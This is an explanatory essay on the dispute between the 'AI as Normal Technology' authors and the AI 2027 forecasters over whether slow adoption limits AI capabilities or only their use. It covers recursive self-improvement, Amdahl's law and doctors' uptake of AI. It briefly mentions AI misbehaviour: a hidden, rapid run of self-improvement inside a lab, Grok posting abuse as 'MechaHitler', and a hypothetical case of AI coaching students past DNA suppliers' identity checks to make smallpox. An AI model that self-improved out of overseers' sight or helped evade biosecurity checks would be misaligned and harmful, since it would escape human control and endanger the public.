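# Does slow adoption limit how fast AI capabilities grow, or only how fast they are used?

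## The dispute and the stages from invention to diffusion

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can sometimes do work that no institution yet lets them do. A language model might, for example, read a tenant's lease, find the clause that an eviction notice breaches and draft a reply about as well as a lawyer would. Where the law bans AI-enabled legal advice, the model could not openly help tenants, though it would be just as capable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) cite such bans in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* as an example of existing rules hindering useful technology. Similarly, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

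Hardly anyone denies that such obstacles exist. The dispute is over whether slow adoption limits only how fast people use AI, or also how fast its capabilities grow. A capability is something a system can do when someone tries it on a task, even if nobody relies on it for that task. The ban may only delay the benefit to tenants while the model's makers go on building better models. Or it may also hold back the next model, because part of lawyering comes only with practice on real clients, and a model that nobody may consult gets no practice.

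Two groups have argued about this since April 2025. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who view AI as a normal technology, expect it to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Daniel Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, expect AI to take over AI research and break with that historical pattern, quite possibly within a few years.

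### Invention, innovation, adoption, diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They divide the path from a technical idea to a changed society into four stages, adapting an older theory of how innovations spread.

Invention is the development of new AI methods that improve what AI can do. The essay's example is large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text. Innovation turns methods into products and applications. Narayanan and Kapoor later described GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as mainly an innovation of this kind, because the big change for everyday users was a switcher that chose the right model for them. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use a technology. OpenAI has sent engineers to work with the tractor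 maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides; a farmer who starts using that advice has adopted it. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and it may require new company structures, habits and laws. In criminal risk prediction, for instance, modern AI methods have barely begun to diffuse, and most tools in use still rely on decades-old statistical techniques.

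The essay's model for that last stage is electrification. The economic historian Paul David found that electric dynamos were widespread but had no visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who electrified saw little gain in efficiency until they redesigned the whole layout of the factory around the production line, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and hiring and training them differently. Industries had to find the right arrangement by experiment. The case shows that the organisation of work can delay the gains from a technology long after the machine itself is ready, but it is not enough on its own to predict how many years the same adjustment will take for AI.

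In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor added a distinction that the four stages had left unclear. "Deployment is not diffusion," they wrote in a guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Deployment means making a model or product available, and with a chatbot that can happen almost overnight for hundreds of millions of people. But people may still be slow to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models (which reason through a problem before they answer) to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

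That figure supports the distinction, though it is weaker evidence of how long diffusion takes. GPT-5's automatic switcher dramatically raised the use of thinking models, so at least some of the delay came from having to choose a model from a menu, and a software release removed that step. Other delays are harder to remove. Air traffic control, another of the guide's examples, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also grant that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. In the 1990s, computers were expensive and dial-up was slow, so people had years to get used to the internet before they had to decide anything about it. With AI, they face a decision as soon as they hear of a new use.

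### What each side predicts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. It is a chronological scenario that draws on trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback. In it, an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, fully automates coding and moves from there to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within 2027. This happens through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. The authors finished a "race" ending first, then wrote a more hopeful "slowdown" ending from roughly the same premises. The title has caused some confusion. In April 2025, 2027 was the authors' mode, the single most likely year for AI of this kind to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which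 they thought its arrival as likely as not, were somewhat later.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a transformation, but over decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean minor. They predict that AI will remain a tool that people can control, that its effects will reach different sectors at different times, and that a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. They call this their median outcome, but they do not put probabilities on it or try to predict what comes after it. They argue that at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world might look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

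The difference in form matters to anyone judging which side is winning, because a scenario with dates can be proved wrong when one of those dates passes. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that when forecasters ask them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look pretty much like 2025. When pressed about 2035 or 2045, they decline to give a scenario because they think such scenarios are meaningful only within the forecasters' own worldview. Their position is consistent, but it means that events can prove the forecasters wrong much sooner than they can prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong.

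### The exchange in 2025

*AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025 and "AI as Normal Technology" two weeks later. The timing was a coincidence (a Knight Institute symposium had set the essay's date), but readers soon treated the two as rivals.

By late May the magazine *Asterisk* had published *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting and risks. It starts from the essay's idea that AI must learn many jobs from real-world experience, which can only be gained slowly, and goes on to cyberattacks, engineered pandemics, openly released models and early-warning signs. Cotra worries about a world in which AI companies apply AI almost exclusively to further AI research, so that outsiders see little change until very late. Narayanan predicts that the effects on everyone else will be gradual whatever happens inside the companies.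 But he agrees that his views would change substantially if a possible sign Cotra describes appeared, in which AI companies defer to their own systems across broad areas of work, including procurement decisions and moving large sums of money.

That summer, the forecasters at AI Futures Project published their own reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six theses it attributes to the essay. Two are about speed, namely that advanced AI will diffuse slowly and that strict speed limits apply to AI progress. The other four concern whether superintelligence is possible, whether people can control AI without first giving it the right aims, and whether governments can put off preparing for speculative or distant risks. The forecasters trace the disagreement to one expectation, that recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and make most arguments about what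 AI cannot do irrelevant.

Narayanan and Kapoor's guide of September 2025 partly answers this reply, which they attribute to *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander. They thought he had mostly talked past them, so they refused to respond point by point and restated their thesis instead. They argue that a long causal chain runs from improvements in capability to effects on society, and that both benefits and risks appear when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. They conclude that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's mind about their view. In a footnote they concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This concession fits a little awkwardly with the main text, because if capability had no bearing on the thesis, no development inside a laboratory could count against it.

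### What both sides agree on

In July 2025, Kapoor, the forecaster Thomas Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Larsen and their colleague Eli Lifland revised until it matched their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement.

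The first is that AI will be a normal technology until strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The five define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, generalise, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans do, faster and more cheaply. Until then, when AI automates a task, the people who did it can probably move to another, and when it automates part of AI research, some other part becomes the bottleneck. The second is that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, things will not be normal at all.

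These two points leave part of the dispute unsettled. The forecasters add in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory can produce strong AGI by scaling up language models. They think building it will take a feedback loop with the real world, and that this loop will determine how quickly it can be built. So the agreement is conditional, and the two sides still disagree about whether the condition can be met soon.

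All five authors also thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark (a standardised test for AI systems) in the technical reports of the leading models of 2025. Yet they would not be surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and they agreed that AI will matter at least as much as the internet. But they interpret the benchmark prediction very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think that top scores are weak evidence of whether AI can replace people at the underlying job, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The forecasters accept that tests differ from real work but think the gap is smaller, and they treat some of the tests as important evidence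 of how close AI is to automating AI research.

The remaining six points are about policy. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with human values, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. Developers should be open about their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and governments need enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing. The diffusion of AI through the economy is generally good. Finally, a rapid, hidden run of AI self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and governments should watch for it. Narayanan and Kapoor signed on to this last point, although they doubted that such a run would get far without real-world data.

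### The forecasters' dates

The Asterisk statement also gives the forecasters' median dates for strong AGI. In November 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031 when *AI 2027* appeared, so each forecast moved two to four years later within eight months.

Forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's measurable predictions with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. This milestone, a lesser one than strong AGI, is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using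 AI for software. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that actual progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

They also settled whether the group's dates allowed for governments or companies choosing to slow down, which had been unclear until then. From August onwards, the forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A delay caused by regulation would therefore not count as a forecasting error, and the new dates can be compared only approximately with those from 2025.

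The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also now puts the chance of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, a milestone very close to strong AGI, at 35–65% before 2028. That is hard to reconcile with the statement they signed a year earlier, which said strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

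Most of the change goes back to one report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, the forecasters calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. They also made simple extrapolations of other trends, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and got dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The revision therefore has some support beyond METR's estimate, though much of that support comes from Anthropic.

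On the same day, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani, a researcher on AI and its governance, announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Kapoor and colleagues still hold that human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will set the pace at which AI transforms society, and they want to use that view as a starting point for research. For example, if clinical trials are the bottleneck for new medicines, STABL would study how to speed up drug testing. They place the group between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want technology to fit institutions as they are. They also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and the first question on their research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, which the April 2025 essay had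 discussed in only a few sentences. They plan to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research.

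## Two claims: slow impact and slow capability

Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "speed limit" for two claims. The impact claim is that AI will change society slowly even if its capabilities grow fast. The capability claim is that capabilities cannot grow much faster than real-world use, because AI systems must learn some capabilities from that use. A person can hold one claim without the other, for example by expecting a laboratory to build an excellent AI doctor next year but hospitals to take twenty years to reorganise around it.

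### Where each claim appears

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument for slow impact holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because the delays they describe come later, in adoption and diffusion. They cite a study of August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The data are more than two years old, but they illustrate the gap between using AI at all and using it often. In their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, they added that they predict slow change because of these delays, not because they expect capabilities to stop improving.

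The capability claim starts in a different section of the essay, on how the external world limits "AI innovation". AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such shortcut exists for important tasks that are hard to simulate and where mistakes have serious consequences. Much of what organisations know has never been written down. AI developers may therefore have to learn sector by sector, and for complex work even firm by firm, while privacy concerns and rules on data sharing keep them from learning everywhere at once. New scientific and social knowledge is even harder to get because it often requires experiments on people, from drug trials to tests of economic policies. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly. This part of the speed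 limit is therefore partly a recommendation, which a society could reject.

Narayanan was more direct in his conversation with Cotra. He said that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations doing real tasks, "and that's what imposes the speed limit". The strongest version of this claim is his and Kapoor's view, in the joint statement in Asterisk, that nobody will develop strong AGI in a laboratory.

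### The premises of the capability claim

The writer Steve Newman took the essay apart in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, and Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed his draft. On his reading, every round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the results of the round before. The argument needs three premises:

1. Work that would transform society takes skills that existing text and simulations do not teach.
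2. AI systems can learn those skills only from real use.
3. Real use grows only as fast as institutions allow.

If all three are true, capability in that kind of work cannot outrun diffusion.

This argument is incomplete because it depends on how much real use the learning takes. If a few thousand cases at one willing hospital were enough, an AI system could become competent long before most hospitals had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about unwritten knowledge supports the argument, since what a system learns at one firm may be of little use at the next. But that is truer of local detail, such as who has to approve a contract, than of general skill. An experienced lawyer who changes firms can still practise law, though she has to learn how the new office works.

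Their best-known example of a system that failed in real use is a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer during testing but came too late to help a real patient. Use in hospitals exposed the fault, but a careful check of the inputs could have found it earlier, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditors to get much better at catching such errors. The case gives hospitals a good reason to be cautious, which supports the impact claim, but it is weaker evidence that the system could have learned what it needed only from use in hospitals.

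The forecasters object to different premises. Cotra questions the premise that simulation cannot teach the necessary skills. She asks what would follow if training on games, code and other simulated work also improved AI at tasks where data are scarce (an effect called transfer). Newman mentions a similar idea, that an AI with superhuman coding skills may have picked up general abilities such as planning along the way. Narayanan accepts this as a fair test. He thinks significant generalisation from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would be strong evidence against the speed limit.

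Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, questions how much real-world use AI needs in order to improve. That depends on its data efficiency, meaning how much it learns from each example, and he sees no reason why this should stay at today's level or stop at the human one. Even if AI must learn from the real world, it might need so little experience that slow adoption would hardly matter. He adds that ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, so some kinds of real use are not scarce. But a conversation about a contract or a rash often ends before anyone knows whether the advice worked, which is the information a system most needs to learn from.

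Alexander also thinks the most aggressive adopters set the pace, rather than cautious institutions, and he points out that AI labs are not heavily regulated. Once labs have superintelligence, he expects them to use it to get around other obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This last point cannot rebut the capability claim, because it assumes that labs have already built the superintelligence whose feasibility is in question.

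The objection from recursive self-improvement can succeed even if all three premises are true of medicine and law, because the argument covers only work that AI must learn from the outside world. A lab can use its newest model for AI research as soon as it is trained, without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it. If that is enough to automate the research, the resulting systems might learn medicine from much less practice. To answer this objection, Narayanan and Kapoor have to show that AI research also depends on something a lab cannot supply quickly.

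### AGI as a joint property of system and environment

Narayanan and Kapoor also have a conceptual reason for doubting that a lab can build strong AGI by itself. In the *Asterisk* statement, they describe AGI, on any definition, as a joint property of the system and its environment. On this view, whether a model is generally intelligent depends partly on where it has to work.

In the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan gives the example of running a company. A company succeeds by having an edge over its rivals, and if every rival can run a copy of the same AI, the AI gives none of them an edge. Cotra agrees that such abilities are relative. She mentions a proposed measure of AI progress, the share of live issues on the software platform GitHub that AI solves instead of people. Once AI can fix one type of problem, people will use it for every problem of that type, and they will be left with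 the problems AI still cannot solve. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about the whole economy in their essay. As automation spreads, people move to other tasks, so the economically valuable tasks that AGI would have to master keep changing.

This is a good reason not to expect any single test to show that AGI has arrived, but it gives little reason to think that development must wait for diffusion. The joint statement's definition of strong AGI compares AI with top humans at learning and adapting, which are abilities people take from one workplace to the next. An AI with those abilities would still need to learn how each new workplace operates, but it might do so at least as quickly as a good new employee. Calling AGI a joint property does not answer the factual question of whether a lab can build such an AI.

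### Do Narayanan and Kapoor confuse the two claims?

In the essay itself, Narayanan and Kapoor do not argue that slow adoption slows progress in AI methods. They define innovation as the development of products and applications, so the limit on "innovation" is a limit on applications. They discuss methods separately and give different reasons why those might advance slowly. For example, researchers crowd around fashionable ideas, and Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have a harder time in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor even allow that recursive self-improvement might speed up methods without limit. As an example of how far methods and applications can diverge, they cite social media companies, which use increasingly general machine learning to recommend posts, though the products around those models can still need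 roughly a million lines of hand-written code.

The line between methods and applications differs from the line between what AI can do and whether people use it. An AI agent that keeps booking the wrong flight lacks a capability in the ordinary sense, even if the essay's scheme puts the fault under "applications". A limit on applications is therefore partly a limit on capability. Narayanan and Kapoor also widened the claim later. Talking to Cotra, Narayanan spoke of a speed limit on "AI development". In the September guide, he and Kapoor wrote that improving the technical design of AI cannot remove the external bottlenecks to "building and deploying" powerful systems, which covers both claims. Two months later they applied the limit to strong AGI. So the charge of conflation is wrong about the essay but partly right about what they wrote afterwards. Alexander blurs the same line when he presents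 a passage about applications as a thesis about "AI progress".

The distinction matters because one claim could be false while the other is true. If a company trained a system entirely in simulation and it designed drugs better than any chemist, that would be strong evidence against the capability claim, but patients would still have to wait for clinical trials. If a small group used AI to cause a disaster while most offices had barely changed, the impact claim would not have accounted for the most important event. Yet the group might have relied only on skills that an AI can learn in a lab, so the capability claim could still hold. Cotra has this second kind of case in mind when she tells Narayanan that they are "almost flipping between existential and universal quantifiers". He is thinking about when AI will have changed every job, while she is asking where the first explosive consequences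 will occur.

Even so, the two claims are not fully independent. If people adopted AI very quickly, capability might still depend on real use, but real use would no longer hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the normal-technology view would have failed or stopped being useful. Their claim that impact will stay slow however fast methods improve depends on their belief that better methods alone will not produce strong AGI. If a lab did produce it, only slow deployment could keep the impact gradual.

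### How much could a real-world bottleneck slow things down?

Suppose an AI system takes 100 months to develop, with 70 spent on lab work and 30 on learning from real use. If AI makes the lab work 10 times faster, it takes 7 months instead of 70. Learning from real use still takes 30, so the whole project takes 37 months and is about 2.7 times faster. Even if the lab work took no time at all, the project would be only about 3.3 times faster. If only 5 of the original 100 months needed real use, the same tenfold gain in the lab would make the project about 6.9 times faster, and the maximum possible speed-up would be 20 times.

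This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. If *f* is the share of the original time spent on the part that isn't sped up, and *s* is the speed-up of the rest, the total speed-up is 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

| Share that needs real use | Lab work 10 times faster | Lab work 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
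| 30% | 2.7 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves apply the law to every kind of bottleneck in AI research, including limits on computing power, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They write that if many stubborn bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts that AI can help with would make overall progress only a little faster. That is right, but it depends heavily on how much of the work is bottlenecked. For a hundredfold speed-up in the other parts to less than double overall progress, about half of the original work has to stay at its old pace. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to know that the share is that high, and they say that finding out could dramatically change estimates of the pace of progress.

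A bottleneck of 30% would not guarantee a slow transition either. A 2.7-fold speed-up would cut the time needed to develop a capability from 30 years to about 11. With a 5% bottleneck, it would take a little over four years. These shares are illustrative, but the forecasters could accept a substantial real-world bottleneck and still expect change much faster than electrification.

The calculation assumes that lab work and real-world learning happen one after the other. If they could run side by side from the start, the project would take 70 months before the speed-up and 30 after it, and real-world learning alone would then determine its length. The calculation also assumes that real-world learning stays at its old pace. If a more data-efficient system needed only a third as much experience, the 30 months would become 10, and the total would fall from 37 months to 17.

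The most important assumption is that the shares are fixed, and the forecasters have good reason to dispute it. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, November 2026) describes companies that hire an expert in, say, cross-border buyouts to design a simulated workplace, with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. Labs buy thousands of these environments and train models in them. When this works, some learning moves from real use into the lab. Cutting the real-world share from 30% to 5% would raise the speed-up in the example from 2.7 to 6.9, a bigger gain than making the lab work instantaneous. However, buying these environments does not prove that the skills carry over to real jobs. New bottlenecks can also appear once old ones are gone. Narayanan and Kapoor note that hardly anyone saw how much energy infrastructure would matter until companies began spending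 hundreds of billions on data centres.

A gain in one part of the work can differ greatly from the gain in the whole. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. That is far more than the doubling in METR's estimate, which concerns benchmark scores, as Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Amdahl's law would predict roughly this difference if a large part of the work had not sped up. But more code does not mean proportionately more useful code, and the slow part could be computing power or human judgement. The comparison does not show whether Anthropic was waiting for lessons from the outside world.

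### The position in 2026

AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) is the annotated transcript of Narayanan's July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. He argued that the normal-technology framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. That exception had been a footnote in the September 2025 guide but was part of the thesis by July 2026.

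Narayanan then narrowed it considerably. He distinguished recursive self-improvement from humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argued that none of these implies any of the others. A lab could achieve recursive self-improvement, he said, but no milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also pointed out that people use the term loosely. It could mean anything from a program that tries many small changes to a model and keeps the ones that help, to replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who do AI research worldwide. He thinks near-term self-improvement could make AI much faster and more efficient, because a computer can check such gains. He expects much slower progress on creativity, which nobody knows how to test properly.

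In 2025, the claim that capabilities will grow slowly rested mainly on the need to learn from the outside world and on the institutions that slow such learning. In the keynote, the main obstacle to humanlike AI is instead that nobody has a reliable way to score creative work. Hospitals and regulators don't cause this problem, and faster adoption would not necessarily solve it.

Narayanan went further than before on economic impact. He agreed with people who say that AGI is already here, if they mean that AI already has the potential to transform the economy, and he said that this potential is "not gated by capability". In his view, realizing it will take a couple of decades of work on reliability, unwritten professional knowledge, regulation and fitting AI into existing systems. He counts reliability as separate from capability, and he reported that over roughly two years of model releases,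 accuracy on his team's two benchmarks rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. But an agent that might fail at any job three times in ten is limited in what it can do, however willing its users are, and better models may be part of the solution.

When Kapoor and colleagues launched STABL in November 2026, they listed four theses, which restate the impact claim but don't include the claim that slow adoption limits capabilities. They now treat that second claim as something to investigate. They say they take recursive self-improvement seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it, and they want to test such forecasts to get early warning.

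Early results suggest that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived. In STABL's first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written, though there were only two. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2 December 2026) reports results on 45 AI research tasks, each with a working baseline and a best possible score. The strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap between the baseline and the best possible score. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. The best possible score can be perfection, such as zero error, which human researchers might not get near either, so the 29.7% average does not mean that AI is 30% of the way to improving itself.

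Such tests also don't rule out a large acceleration before AI can do the whole job alone. METR's estimate concerns AI that helps human researchers, and the forecasters do not expect a sudden break. Alexander agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's role in research will grow gradually, but he thinks the growth could still become extremely fast. He compares this growth to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but very steep. If he is right, watching for a discontinuity could be the wrong way to tell when Narayanan's exception applies.

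## Whose pace of adoption matters

The third premise of the capability claim is that real use grows only as fast as institutions allow. But the pace of adoption varies widely. A hospital may take a year to choose software that one of its doctors could open on her phone in a minute. Narayanan and Kapoor take most of their evidence from slow adopters, while the forecasters take most of theirs from fast ones, so each side can be right about its own examples.

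### The slow adopters

In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of "predictive optimization", in which an organisation predicts what a person will do, or what will happen to them, and uses the prediction to make a decision about them. Examples include predicting crime, insurance risk and child maltreatment. According to their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, most of these tools use decades-old statistical methods, usually regression on a few hand-picked factors. More complex methods were rare, and none of the tools used transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models.

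Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that diffusion in these fields lags decades behind innovation, and they think safety is a major reason. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to predict its behavior outside tests. Their main example is Epic's sepsis tool, which failed in hospitals. Regulators often enforce this caution. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to remain slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

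This is good evidence about the decisions on the list, but the list covers only official decisions about individuals, where one would expect institutions to be most careful. Safety may not explain all of the lag. If a newer method predicts reoffending no better than regression does, a court that keeps using regression has not fallen behind.

### The fast adopters

In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. His first example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In July 2025 Grok's makers released an untested update, and for hours it called itself "MechaHitler" and posted graphic abuse. The company briefly took it down, and once it was restored, millions of people went back to asking it factual questions.

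Alexander's stronger argument is that individuals can start using language models without waiting for their institutions to adopt them. To install a sepsis predictor, a hospital's medical director has to sit through long meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire experts to connect the software and send doctors for training. With a language model, a doctor can type in a treatment plan and ask whether anything is missing. Alexander, a doctor himself, reports that he and a growing number of his colleagues do this regularly. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In his view, the tools on Narayanan and Kapoor's list are outdated technology from the 2010s.

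AI labs, governments and armed forces are the adopters that matter most in the forecasters' scenario. Alexander's evidence for them is uneven. He says labs already use their latest models in their own work. For governments, he cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. He also mentions press reports that the Trump administration may have used a chatbot to work out its April 2025 tariffs, which the administration denied. For the military, he points to $800 million in contracts between the Defense Department and four AI companies, though these show that the department intends to use AI, not that it has done so. He accepts that industry faces more barriers, especially where companies need to use robots or refit factories.

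Only the labs' own adoption of AI directly helps make AI more capable. An official who asks a chatbot for a tariff formula may change the world economy, but this doesn't make the next model more capable. Government and military use therefore matters mainly for the impact claim, except where it brings the labs money, data or political protection.

### Doctors as a test case

Both sides cite doctors' use of AI as evidence. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor examined an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors said they used AI. That majority included doctors who used it only to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this use more serious but still sensible, because even an unreliable system can help catch errors.

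The AMA's next survey, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), covered 1,692 doctors in January and February. Its headline figure for professional use of AI is 81%, but this includes 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. The share who used at least one tool was 72%, up from 48% in 2024. The 2024 figure suggests that Alexander's 76% was too high for American doctors as a whole at the time. The share using AI for assistive diagnosis was still only 17%, up from 12%.

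However, the share of doctors who used AI to summarise research and standards of care grew fastest, from 13% to 39%. A doctor who looks up how to treat an unusual infection might well report this as summarising research in a survey, even though the summary could determine what she prescribes. So the figure for diagnosis alone probably understates how much AI influences clinical decisions.

A study in the medical journal *JAMA*, described in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, supports this reading. Researchers analysed how American doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of their queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment, and about 14% concerned diagnosis. They often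 asked about matters outside their own specialty. Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, contrasted this rapid uptake with electronic health records, which spread slowly and only after the government stepped in. By November 2026, more than half of doctors in a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, said they used AI every day (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). Doximity offers AI tools itself, so its figure deserves some caution.

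The third premise looks false for advice. Hundreds of thousands of clinicians began consulting AI within two and a half years, far faster than hospitals usually change. But the doctor still makes the decision and is responsible for it. Institutions still have a great deal of control over whether an AI system can treat patients by itself. In the AMA survey, 88% of doctors said that proof of safety and effectiveness was important for bringing more AI into their practice, and clear liability rules were among their top priorities for regulation. This control limits what the forecasters can conclude from fast adoption, because an AI doctor that must learn by treating patients can't get that practice by answering questions.

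### The first adopter and the last

Cotra's distinction between universal and existential quantifiers is about which adopter's pace matters. The date by which AI will have changed every job depends on the slowest adopter, while the date of the first explosive consequences depends on the fastest.

Suppose 99 organisations take twenty years to adopt a system and one takes one year. The average of about 19.8 years is close to the time the whole sector needs to change, but it overstates the first organisation's adoption time by almost nineteen years, which matters to anyone worried about what that organisation will do.

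Cotra and Narayanan tested the distinction on a hypothetical case. Cotra imagined a randomised trial showing that AI could talk ordinary high school students through making smallpox, including how to order the DNA fragments and get past the suppliers' identity checks. Slow adoption by hospitals and courts would not reduce that danger. OpenAI alone has more than a billion active users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit*. If one in ten million of them wanted to try this, that would be about 100 people, and a national survey of a few thousand adults would almost certainly miss them all.

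Narayanan answered that the attacker needs more than advice. He would rather tighten the other steps than pause AI development, for instance by screening orders for the necessary materials and improving identity checks. This is a good reply to the idea that one person with a chatbot is enough. But those safeguards have to spread too, and an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen its orders. The first person to adopt the dangerous use can attack before the last supplier adopts the safeguard, so slow diffusion makes the world less safe in this case.

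Narayanan conceded that people will face massive risks long before AI automates everything, though he questioned how much AI adds to them. He could imagine supporting some kind of pause if the trial's evidence were compelling and the pause would keep the capability from attackers. It would not do so if openly available models were just as good.

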